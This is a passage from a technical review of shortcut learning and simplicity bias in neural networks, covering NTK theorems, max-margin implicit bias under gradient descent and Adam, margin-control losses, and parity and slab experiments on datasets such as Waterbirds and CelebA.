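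Theorem 4.2 covers the lazy regime with a narrower dataset. The first coordinate is exactly γ or −γ. The other d − 1 coordinates are all 0 in the negative class, and each is +1 or −1 in the positive class. For large d and γ between 7 and ε√d, where ε is a small constant, the largest-margin classifier under the NTK again assigns labels by the first coordinate. It does so even though the nonlinear coordinates are far more numerous and have a combined length of √(d − 1) in a positive example, well above γ. Having many coordinates with a large combined length thus doesn't guarantee a feature an advantage when those coordinates share no common direction, although the linear coordinate again has a much wider gap than each of the others.

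### Measurements on image features

To test for the bias in practice, Morwani and colleagues passed images through a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a network with one hidden layer on the resulting 2,048 numbers per image. In the rich regime, they took the subspace spanned by the top singular directions of the network's first-layer weights. The table gives their results for Waterbirds, Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), a two-class version of Imagenette, and MNIST-CIFAR, which joins a digit and a photograph in each image.

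| Dataset | Subspace dimension | Accuracy | Accuracy with the rest swapped | Accuracy with the subspace swapped | Loss of accuracy for a new model without the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 2.0 points |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 7.7 points |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 0.4 points |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 0.7 points |

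On Waterbirds, the first model got almost all of its accuracy from three of 2,048 directions, and a new model could do nearly as well without them. The new model's errors also overlapped less with the first model's than the errors of a second network trained in the usual way did.

Some of these low dimensions are unsurprising. A linear classifier needs one direction for two classes and at most nine for ten classes. Three of the four networks used about that many, and the Waterbirds network needed two more. Morwani and colleagues provide stronger evidence from the full ImageNet dataset, where a linear classifier could use up to 999 directions but a subspace of 150 dimensions was enough. Swapping everything outside that subspace changed 13% of the predictions, while swapping the subspace changed nearly all of them.

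In the lazy regime, the first-layer weights didn't concentrate in a few directions, but researchers could still find a small subspace by searching for one that preserved the predictions. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.7% with six directions. This worked less well on ten-class Imagenette, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.3% with fifteen directions.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* lists low-dimensional projections among the measures that rely on carefully controlled datasets. That criticism seems too strong for this test, which needs only a trained model and its data. The test's main limitation is that it doesn't identify what the subspace represents, so the three directions in the Waterbirds result could describe birds, backgrounds or a mixture.

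### Noise dimension

Irrelevant coordinates make a useful feature harder to find because some of them correlate with the labels by chance. Suppose one coordinate equals the label and N others are random, each +1 or −1. After one gradient step on n examples, the useful coordinate has a weight of 1, in suitable units, and each random coordinate has a weight of about 1/√n, positive or negative. On a new example, the useful coordinate contributes 1 towards the right answer, while the random ones add noise with a standard deviation of √(N/n). With 100 examples, the model is right about 98% of the time when N is 25, 84% when N is 100 and 54% when N is 10,000.

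A larger footprint compensates for this. With k copies of the useful coordinate, its contribution rises to k while the noise stays the same, so ten copies bring the accuracy at N = 10,000 back to 84%. A different penalty on the weights can also help. Li, Zhang and Arora describe a 2004 result by Ng, who constructed tasks on which logistic regression with a penalty on the weights' absolute values needs far fewer examples than any rotation-invariant learner. The advantage grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. This penalty tends to set small weights that arise by chance to zero, but a rotation-invariant learner can't favour solutions that use few coordinates.

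Noise coordinates also let a model memorise exceptions. In the linear Waterbirds example of the previous section, the background's larger scale stopped mattering once training converged, because only one solution was best. If each image also has its own noise pattern, many solutions fit the training set perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero weights again converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

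Suppose the background has a scale of 3, the bird has a scale of 1, and each image contains N noise coordinates of size 0.1. A model that uses only the bird needs a squared weight of 1 to give all 100 images an output of size 1 with the right sign. Using the background takes a squared weight of only 1/9, but the model must then use the noise patterns of the 5 exceptions to move their outputs from −1 to +1, which adds about 2,000/N in total. The background solution's total squared weight is therefore 2.11 with 1,000 noise coordinates, which is more than the bird solution's, and 0.31 with 10,000, which is less. The best solution would mix the two, but it shifts towards the background as N grows.

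Experiments with larger models fit this account. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random nonlinear features of the Waterbirds images, giving extra weight to the rare groups. With 90 features, the error on the worst group was 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. In synthetic data, replacing the spurious feature with noise removed the harm caused by larger models. The random features were functions of the images, so the experiment didn't add irrelevant inputs, but it gave the classifier more dimensions to memorise with.

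### Large footprint, many directions

An image background covers many pixels, but a predictor may need either few or many directions to use it. If 200 pixels are slightly brighter for water than for land, a single direction, their average brightness, captures the difference. Suppose instead that the 200 pixels form 100 pairs, and each pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two pixels in a pair match 60% of the time on water and 40% of the time on land. Every weighted sum of the pixels then has the same average in both classes. Counting the matches in all 100 pairs identifies the background about 98% of the time, but counting them in only 10 pairs identifies it 73% of the time, so an accurate predictor needs most of the 200 dimensions.

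Networks can use a pattern whether or not a few input directions capture it. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added class-dependent noise to whole images. One kind shifted the average brightness, which is a single direction in pixel space. Another turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, with a different percentage for each class. No small set of pixel directions captures that percentage, because the altered pixels fall in different places each time. Standard networks classified images with either kind of noise almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell close to chance without the noise.

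Colour may give networks a simpler way to use the background in Waterbirds. When Hermann and colleagues made the backgrounds grey, the networks relied more on the bird, even though the background covered as many pixels as before. The number of pixels therefore can't be the whole explanation, but removing colour also removes some information and some signal, so the result doesn't isolate subspace dimension. Morwani and colleagues measured their three-dimensional subspace in a pretrained network's output. One direction in that output can depend on thousands of directions in the photograph, so the background needn't be low-dimensional in the image itself. The same background can therefore support both the claim that networks favour features with many dimensions and the claim that they favour predictors with few.

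## Margin

A feature's margin is the gap it leaves between the classes. The margin grows with the feature's scale, but it depends on the hardest example rather than the average one. In Waterbirds, the background alone leaves no gap, because any boundary based only on it misclassifies 5% of the images. A theory that explains shortcuts by wide margins must therefore explain how the model handles these exceptions.

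### Two kinds of margin

The input-space margin of an example is its distance from the decision boundary, or the smallest change to its pixels that would change the prediction. The normalised margin of a model is its smallest signed output, y f(x), on the training set, divided by a norm such as the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Without the division, doubling the weights of a linear model would double the margin without changing any decision.

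For a linear model without a bias term, the normalised margin with the Euclidean norm equals the smallest input-space margin. The two can differ if the model has a bias term and the norm includes it. Suppose the training set has only two examples, x = 5 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1.

| Model | Signed outputs | Normalised margin | Boundary | Smallest distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
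| f = x/2 − 1/2 | 2 and 1 | 1.41 | x = 1 | 2 |
| f = x/3 − 2/3 | 1 and 1 | 1.34 | x = 2 | 3 |

The first model has the larger normalised margin, and the second has the larger input-space margin.

In nonlinear networks the disagreement can be much larger. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and d-dimensional inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If the number of examples grows in proportion to d, some network classifies them all correctly with input-space margins proportional to √d. But gradient training that reaches zero loss ends at a network whose margins stay bounded however large d is. Adding the same short vector to every example in one class and subtracting it from every example in the other changes all the predictions. The proof relies on the tendency of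 training to produce a large normalised margin, so a bias toward one kind of margin can leave the other small. Shah and colleagues also found small input-space margins in networks that could have had wider ones.

### What gradient descent maximises

Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower its logistic loss by enlarging its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction is that of the solution to

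minimise ‖w‖² subject to y w·x ≥ 1 for every training example.

This solution has the largest possible normalised margin under the Euclidean norm. The result holds for any linearly separable dataset and any starting weights, if the step size is small enough and the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. In least squares, the solution does depend on the starting weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the maximum margin singles out one solution in separable classification, as the minimum norm does in linear regression.

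The result follows from the gradient weight, which is about exp(−y f(x)) for large signed outputs. An example with a signed output of 5 therefore has about 150 times the weight of one with a signed output of 10. As the outputs grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest signed outputs, and each step raises those outputs.

The direction converges slowly. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction is proportional to 1/log t. Between the thousandth and the millionth step, the loss can fall by a factor of 1,000 while the error in the direction halves.

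The minimum-norm problem favours features with a large scale. Suppose one coordinate is 10z and another is y, where z equals y on every example. A weight of 0.1 on the first coordinate alone gives every example a signed output of 1, with a squared norm of 0.01. The second coordinate alone needs a weight of 1, with a squared norm of 1. The minimum-norm solution uses both, and the larger feature supplies 99% of the output, as in the sharing rule for redundant features.

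A single exception removes this advantage if the model has no other coordinates to use. On an example where z = −y, the first coordinate pushes the output the wrong way. The two weights must then satisfy w₂ + 10w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ − 10w₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest-norm solution puts a weight of 1 on the second coordinate and 0 on the first.

### The optimiser determines the norm

The Euclidean norm in this result comes from gradient descent. For Adam, *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that the relevant norm is the largest absolute weight. In the example with two redundant features, both weights are 1/11 under Adam, so the larger feature supplies 91% of the output instead of 99%.

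That proof leaves out the small constant ε that Adam normally adds to avoid dividing by zero, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, include ε and show that when it is small, the model first comes close to the solution for the largest-weight norm and moves towards the Euclidean one only much later. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the updates begin to resemble gradient descent after a time proportional to (log 1/ε)², but reaching a given Euclidean margin takes a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows, using constructed datasets, that Adam can also converge to the Euclidean solution when the batch size is one.

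The solution with the widest margin depends on the optimiser as well as the data, and a real training run may stop before it gets close to that solution.

### Shortcuts with memorised exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use the max-margin result to explain why models rely on a shortcut even when the core feature determines the label exactly. In their data, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the shortcut z equals y with probability ρ. The input has d coordinates:

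x = [Bz, y, δ],

where B is the scale of the shortcut and δ consists of d − 2 independent noise values with variance 1. The second coordinate alone gives a perfect classifier, so z adds no information.

Suppose that the training set has n examples, and that z ≠ y on k of them, which Puli and colleagues call the leftover group. Their Theorem 1 states that if n is large enough, the max-margin classifier satisfies B w_z > w_y with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) under three conditions:

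- k < n/10, so exceptions are rare.
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), so the model has enough noise coordinates to memorise the exceptions.
- B > C₂ √(d/k), so the shortcut's scale is large.

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants. If B w_z > w_y, the shortcut outweighs the core feature on every new exception, and the model's accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%.

The proof compares the cheapest classifier that relies more on the shortcut with the cheapest one that relies at least as much on the core feature. To bound the first, Puli and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the core feature. It puts a weight of about 1/B on the shortcut, which gives the ordinary examples a signed output of 1 and the exceptions −1. Its noise weights are 2/d times the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A noise vector has a squared length of about d, so these weights raise each exception's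 output by about 2, from −1 to +1. On the ordinary examples they add only chance overlaps, typically of size 2√(k/d). If those overlaps are negligible, the squared norm is about

1/B² + 4k/d.

With B = 10, 20 exceptions and 2,000 dimensions, this comes to 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

The rival classifier can use noise too, so its squared norm can also be well below 1. The proof shows that it is at least about 1/(4 + d/(10k)), which is 0.07 in the same example. As d grows, both classifiers can fit examples through noise with a smaller squared norm, so the 1/B² that the shortcut adds must shrink as well, which is why there is a condition on B.

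The memorisation is the same as in the earlier Waterbirds calculation with noise coordinates, where using the background and the noise together takes a smaller weight norm than using the bird. Puli and colleagues go further by proving that this can happen with fewer weights than training examples. But the constant C₁ in their proof is more than 5 million, so even one exception among 1,000 examples would require over 40 million dimensions. For the theorem to apply with fewer weights than examples, the training set would need more than 100 million examples. A tighter proof might reduce these numbers, but the current theorem shows only that the effect is possible, and the evidence that it occurs at ordinary sizes comes from experiments.

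In the main experiment, Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9, then tested it on data with ρ = 0.1. The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't, which made up 90% of the test set. A network with 200 hidden units also stayed below 40% on similar data, with 3,000 training examples and d = 100.

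With d = 800, a small penalty on the squared weights (a ridge penalty) raised the accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties lowered it below its level with no penalty. Both the ridge penalty and a tight limit on the weights favour the larger feature. In another run, with d = 200, the linear model still gave the shortcut some weight but classified all the test examples correctly. A max-margin classifier can therefore use a shortcut without it causing any errors.

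Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the role of noise in a similar model. Without noise specific to each example, the model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the exceptions, and generalised well. With that noise, it memorised the exceptions and kept relying on the shortcut. They prove both outcomes for linear models as the training set grows.

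### Making the outputs equal

A max-margin classifier must give every training example a signed output of at least 1, but some outputs can be much larger than others. Puli and colleagues propose requiring them all to be equal. Their Theorem 2 shows that, for the same data with d < n, if a linear classifier gives every training example the same signed output b > 0, then with probability 1 its weight on the core feature is b and all its other weights are zero.

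The shortcut adds B w_z to the output on an ordinary example and subtracts it on an exception. Equal outputs therefore require w_z = 0, unless the noise exactly cancels the difference. Random noise can't do that for every example at once when there are more examples than weights. A classifier whose signed outputs all equal 1 has zero squared error, so Theorem 2 agrees with the earlier result that scale has no effect on a unique least-squares solution. If d exceeds n, many classifiers can give equal outputs, including some that use the shortcut, and the theorem no longer applies.

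To encourage equal outputs, Puli and colleagues use losses that fall as the signed output m = y f(x) rises to a certain point and then increase again. They call these margin-control losses. With ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), the four versions are:

- σ-damp: ℓ(m · (1 − σ(m/T))), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and T is a constant. The loss is lowest when m is about 1.28T.
- σ-stitch: ℓ(m) up to a threshold u, and ℓ(2u − m) above it.
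- marg-log: ℓ(m) + λ log(1 + m²), where λ sets the size of the penalty.
- Spectral decoupling: ℓ(m) + λm², which Pezeshki and colleagues had derived from gradient starvation theory.

On the synthetic data, linear models trained with these losses learned to rely on the core feature and reached perfect or near-perfect test accuracy. Puli and colleagues then tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, averaged over two runs.

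| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| σ-damp | 78.6% | 79.4% | 69.6% |
| σ-stitch | 75.9% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| marg-log | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |

All four losses beat cross-entropy on all three datasets, including when the researchers chose the settings without using information about the groups.

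These results are better evidence that the losses work than that the explanation is right. The networks have far more parameters than training examples, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover them. The image networks used Adam for at most 100 epochs, which may be too short for the Euclidean margin to matter. More than three quarters of the examples in each dataset belong to one class, so Puli and colleagues gave the two classes different targets or weights. Some of the improvement may come from correcting this imbalance.

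With ordinary cross-entropy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. The best run had a high learning rate and a loss of about 0.4 on both ordinary examples and exceptions, which corresponds to a signed output of only about 0.7. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay keep the outputs from growing, and so act like margin control.

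*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) confirms on a wide range of datasets and architectures that large learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts. But it emphasises a different mechanism, in which the model makes confident mistakes on the exceptions. Such mistakes have a gradient weight close to 1, so the exceptions keep a strong influence on training. The benefit of large learning rates is therefore not clear evidence for the margin account.

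### Does the preference survive margin control?

Lim and colleagues argue that the search for a large margin isn't the only major cause of shortcut learning. They analyse a linear model trained with squared loss on unlimited data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water. Cluster k contains a fraction π_k of the examples and is centred at μ_k. The examples scatter around the centres equally in every direction, with an average variance of s.

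The NTK of a linear model is proportional to the inner product of two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are therefore weighted sums of the input coordinates, and the weights are eigenvectors of the average of xxᵀ over the data. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is

s + π_k‖μ_k‖².

This has the same form as the learning rate that Vasudeva and colleagues derived for classes that differ in frequency, so the model again learns larger clusters faster. The largest clusters consist of examples with the shortcut, so Lim and colleagues conclude that shortcuts correspond to the top eigenfunctions.

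They also derive the model's weights after training. Multiplying the weight for cluster k by the length of μ_k gives the size of the output at the cluster's centre:

π_k‖μ_k‖² / (s + π_k‖μ_k‖²).

When two clusters contain 45% and 5% of the data and their centres have length 1, their outputs are 0.64 and 0.17 at s = 0.25, and 0.98 and 0.83 at s = 0.01. Without any scatter both outputs are 1, so the larger cluster's advantage after training depends entirely on the variance within clusters. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small ReLU network that classified four clusters in a plane. Changing the cluster sizes moved the boundary only if the clusters were broad.

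Squared loss doesn't keep falling as outputs grow, so this preference can't come from margin maximisation. Lim and colleagues connect the result with margin control by proving that cross-entropy with spectral decoupling yields the same direction as squared loss when λ tends to infinity. A heavy penalty keeps all outputs close to zero, where every example has a gradient weight of about 0.5. The loss is then approximately a constant minus y f(x)/2 plus the penalty, which amounts to squared loss with a small target.

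This corollary seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, who found that spectral decoupling removed the reliance on the shortcut. The results differ because, in their model, the noise is in separate coordinates and the core feature is exact. Suppose instead that both informative coordinates also have noise of variance s. With B = 10, ρ = 0.9 and unlimited data, the least-squares solution gives the following contributions to the output (each weight times its feature's scale).

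| Variance s | Shortcut | Core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

With no noise in these coordinates, a model trained with squared loss uses only the core feature, consistent with Theorem 2. With a noise variance of 0.5, it relies more on the shortcut. But at that variance the core feature gives the right label only 92% of the time and the shortcut about 90%, so the optimal classifier would use both. Some of the preference for the shortcut that remains after controlling for margin is therefore reasonable use of an informative feature. It would count as a shortcut bias, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, only where it exceeds the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut.

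The two theories explain shortcut learning differently. Puli and colleagues assume an exact core feature and a finite training set whose exceptions the model can memorise. Lim and colleagues assume unlimited data, which rules out memorisation, and they include scatter that can make the core feature unreliable. Their result restricts where the margin account applies but doesn't refute it.

Their experiments on photographs add less evidence. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, separately with cross-entropy, squared loss, and cross-entropy with spectral decoupling at λ = 0.1. For each dataset they defined a "shortcut label" by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set. In Waterbirds, this label counts an image as a waterbird only if it shows a waterbird on water. Under all three losses, the shortcut label aligned better than the true label with the top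 eigenvectors of the network's NTK. The network's predictions also matched the shortcut label on about 83% of the Waterbirds test images, compared with 82% for the true label.

This agreement is partly built in because the researchers chose the shortcut label to match the network's predictions. The two labels differ only for waterbirds on land, and the network classified 53% of those as landbirds. Still, spectral decoupling at one fixed strength left much of the problem unsolved in this experiment. Even when Puli and colleagues tuned the method and its targets for each class, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 80.5%.

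Another experiment by Lim and colleagues counts against using top eigenfunctions to identify shortcuts. They made the birds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 without pretraining. A label that depended only on the background aligned less well with the NTK than the true label did, yet the network's final test predictions were closer to the background label. The network at first classified every image as a landbird, the more common class, and the true label was closer to those initial predictions.

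Other work gives independent reasons to think that margin maximisation isn't necessary for a shortcut preference. Hermann and colleagues trained their networks with squared loss and still found that they relied too much on amplified shortcuts. The preference can also begin with the first gradient steps. In an NTK model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that the output from the shortcut initially grows faster than the output from the core feature exactly when

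β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the two features and α is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut matches the label. At α = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. The loss on the exceptions then rises from the start of training, before the model has fitted the data and long before its weights could approach the max-margin direction.

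## Degree of nonlinearity

Rescaling a feature can change its magnitude and margin, but not whether it needs a curved boundary. In Waterbirds, a threshold on an image's average blueness might distinguish a lake from a forest, while recognising a bill requires combining many pixels in a particular arrangement. According to several theories, the lake is easier because its relation to the label is closer to linear. These theories measure nonlinearity in different ways and can give different answers about which of two features is harder.

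### Pieces, frequency and degree

Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone. A coordinate that is positive in one class and negative in the other needs one piece, a single threshold. In a k-slab, the two classes alternate along a coordinate in k separate intervals, so a classifier needs k − 1 thresholds.

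Frequency measures how often the label changes over a given distance. For evenly spaced slabs across a fixed range, both frequency and the number of pieces rise with k. The two measures can disagree when the scale or spacing changes. Multiplying a 5-slab coordinate by ten cuts the frequency to a tenth but still leaves four pieces. A 3-slab with a very narrow middle interval has only two pieces but requires high frequencies.

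A third measure, degree, applies when the inputs are bits with values of +1 or −1. Any function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of the bits. The degree is the number of bits in the longest product.

### Parity and staircase functions

Two functions of the same degree can differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose the label is the product of three bits,

y = x₁x₂x₃,

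which is called a parity. Any one or two of these bits say nothing about the label. If the three bits are hidden among 50, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a learner that has found two of the right bits does no better than chance. Lack of data isn't the obstacle. With 20 random examples, the chance that any wrong triple fits them all is below 2%. The hard part is the search, and for a parity of 10 bits among 50 there are more than 10 billion candidates.

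A staircase function of the same degree gives the learner a path to follow. Let the label be the sign of

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

As a polynomial, this label equals (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃)/2, so its degree is also 3. But x₁ alone gives the right label 75% of the time. The learner can find x₁ first, then test products of x₁ with one other bit, and then add a third bit, which takes at most 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 trials.

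The computation needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, while for a staircase it grows only polynomially. Qiu and colleagues use both kinds of function in their experiments because of this contrast. The difficulty depends on whether the smaller products carry any signal, which can't be determined from the degree alone.

The number of linear pieces also doesn't capture the difficulty of a parity. The parity of k bits depends only on their sum and alternates as the sum rises, so k parallel boundaries are enough. Qiu and colleagues show that k + 1 ReLU units can compute it. So 11 units can represent a 10-bit parity, which by this count is no more complex than an 11-slab on one coordinate. The parity is hard to learn because the network has to find the right 10 bits first.

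### Features hidden behind random layers

The second factor that Hermann and colleagues vary in their synthetic data is nesting, which measures nonlinearity by the number of random layers between a feature and the input. The vector that carries each latent first passes through tanh(100x). For a nested feature, it then passes through a random network with the same activation function. Each extra layer makes the latent harder to recover, although it discards none of the ordering.

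In their experiment, the two features had the same amplification. The researchers varied how many extra layers hid the core feature and added none to the shortcut. The trained networks were biased toward the less deeply nested feature.

However, nesting makes the rule more complex and also weakens the signal available to a linear model, so the experiment doesn't separate nonlinearity from signal magnitude. With these settings, the later layers push nearly every value close to +1 or −1. If two inputs to a very wide layer of this kind have a correlation of 0.95, their outputs have a correlation of about 0.80, which falls to about 0.40 after two more layers. Examples of the same class therefore become less similar, and the average difference between the classes shrinks.

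### One linear coordinate against many slabs

Shah and colleagues give a theorem and experiments on the preference for fewer pieces. The theorem concerns a dataset called LSN, for linear, slab and noise. The first coordinate equals the label y. The second is 0 in the negative class and randomly +1 or −1 in the positive class, which makes it a 3-slab. The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise.

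The network has one hidden layer of h ReLU units, and training changes only the weights into that layer. It minimises the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y f(x)),

which is zero once the signed output reaches 1. Theorem 1 assumes small random starting weights, large mini-batches and a number of examples at least proportional to d². After a constant number of steps, which doesn't grow with d, every hidden unit has weights of about

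- 2/√h in absolute value on the linear coordinate, and
- at most C/(√(dh) log d) on the slab coordinate, where C is a constant.

The result holds with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The network then has test error close to zero and relies almost entirely on the linear coordinate.

The first gradient steps show why. The outputs start near zero, so every example has equal weight in the gradient. For a given unit, the update to a coordinate's weight is proportional to the average of y times that coordinate over the examples that activate the unit. This product is always 1 for the linear coordinate. For the slab coordinate, it is 0 on negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 on positive ones, so it averages to almost zero. After a few steps, about half the units are active on each example, and each adds about 2/h to the signed output, bringing it to about 1. The hinge loss then vanishes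 before the slab weights have moved much.

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training would continue past this point. However, Morwani and colleagues prove that infinitely wide networks show the same exclusive reliance at the end of training. The gap between the classes is also twice as wide on the linear coordinate as on the slab. Shah and colleagues say their claim still holds when the linear coordinate has a much smaller margin.

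The argument also depends on the slab's symmetry. A 4-slab whose classes alternate as negative, positive, negative, positive needs three pieces, more than the 3-slab. But a single threshold classifies 75% of its examples correctly, and its weight has a nonzero gradient from the first step. Like a staircase, it has a linear part that the network can learn first. The theorem is therefore better evidence that networks neglect features without any linear signal than that they neglect features with more pieces.

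The experiments controlled for the gap between neighbouring regions of opposite classes by setting it to 0.2 on every coordinate, linear or slab, with all coordinates ranging from −1 to 1. One dataset had a linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and each of the 50 determined the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on it, then shuffled either the linear coordinate or all the slabs. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1 when the logits rank every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 when the ranking is random.

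Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the AUC to about 0.5. Shuffling all the slabs left the AUC at 1.0 and barely changed the logits, so the slabs weren't adding to the networks' confidence either. A network with 2,000 hidden units behaved the same way on data with 249 slab coordinates and one linear coordinate. A classifier that used all 250 coordinates could have had a margin up to about 16 times as wide.

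The networks could learn the slabs, since networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples. Changing the optimiser, activation function, initial weight scale or amount of regularisation did not affect the preference for the simpler feature. The preference also appeared when no feature was linear, as networks trained on one 5-slab and many 7-slabs relied only on the 5-slab. This is the study's best evidence that the number of pieces matters beyond the difference between linear and nonlinear, though the 5-slab also has the lower frequency.

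Another experiment makes margin a less likely explanation. Shah and colleagues gave ten 5-slab coordinates a margin of 0.05 and ten 7-slab coordinates a margin of 0.15. They then used adversarial training, which adds small harmful changes to the inputs and so rewards a wide margin. The networks combined several of the simpler 5-slab coordinates but still ignored the 7-slab ones.

Simplicity doesn't fully explain why the reliance is so exclusive. When all the coordinates were 5-slabs, and so equally simple, networks trained from different random starting weights relied on different coordinates. A network may concentrate on a few sufficient features even when none is simpler than the rest.

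The starting weights could also weaken the preference. Shah and colleagues took networks that already classified by 7-slabs and continued training them on data with a linear coordinate. The networks began to use the linear coordinate but kept relying partly on the slabs. When Shah and colleagues first mixed an equal or larger share of random weights into the trained ones, the networks ended up using only the linear coordinate.

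### Digits and photographs

To test the preference on images, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. Shuffling the digits reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, while shuffling the photographs left it at 1.00. Two other combinations of digits and objects gave the same result.

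A network trained only on the photographs classified 95.4% of them correctly, so they can be learned. But this experiment tests nonlinearity less directly than the slabs do, because nobody counted the linear pieces that either half requires. The digits are also bright shapes on a plain background and vary less than the photographs, so they may be easier for several reasons.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make a network use the photographs. The method trains a small fully connected network in successive rounds. After each round, it finds the three input directions to which each weight matrix responds most strongly (its top singular vectors). It then restarts training from new weights and removes these directions, along with those found in earlier rounds, from all further weights and gradient updates.

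In the first round, the strongest directions in the first layer detected digits. When Yunis replaced each digit with one from the other class, the error was close to 100%, and replacing the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, replacing the photographs raised the error to at least 60%, while replacing the digits raised it much less than before. Error on normal test images also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify.

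Two simpler changes did not have this effect: removing directions from the weights treated as a single long vector, and using the Muon optimiser. Muon's failure suggests that equalising the speed of learning isn't enough when one feature already fits every training example.

Yunis treats the strongest directions of the weights as the simple features, a definition based more on magnitude than on linear pieces. The later networks used the photographs mainly because the method had destroyed the signal from the digits. The experiment therefore resembles the one in which Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, but it doesn't require knowing in advance which feature to remove.

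The method didn't carry over to larger image networks. Yunis trained a linear classifier for a different task on the combined representations of ten networks. Its accuracy was 30.4% with networks trained using the method and 29.8% with networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The representations of the networks trained using the method were also about as similar to one another as those of the ordinary networks. Yunis thinks the later networks may have relearned the same features in rearranged form.

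### A simpler shortcut slows the core feature

In Shah and colleagues' noiseless data, the simple feature always predicts the label, so no example requires the network to learn anything else. Qiu and colleagues study data in which the simple feature sometimes fails. Their inputs consist of bits, and the label is given by the core feature, a Boolean function of one group of bits. The shortcut is a lower-degree function of a separate group, and it agrees with the core feature on a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining bits are noise.

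For parities, Qiu and colleagues calculate how strongly the first gradient step distinguishes the useful bits from the noise. They consider a hidden unit whose weights all start equal, so it is active when most of the bits are +1. The gradient for bit j's weight depends on the average of y·x_j over the inputs that activate the unit. If the label y is a parity of c bits that include x_j, x_j cancels out and the product is a parity of the other c − 1 bits. If the parity does not include x_j, the product is a parity of c + 1 bits.

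Let ξ_k be the correlation between a majority vote over all n bits and a parity of k of them. For a core parity of c bits and a shortcut parity of s bits, the gap between useful and noise bits is

- ½ (ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}) for the core feature, and
- (λ − ½)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1}) for the shortcut.

A majority vote is only weakly related to a parity of many bits, so the gap shrinks quickly as the degree rises. With 51 bits and λ = 0.9, the gap is about 600 times larger for a 4-bit shortcut than for a 10-bit core feature. An 8-bit shortcut has the larger gap only if it agrees with the core feature on more than about 59% of examples. Complexity and predictivity therefore trade off from the first step.

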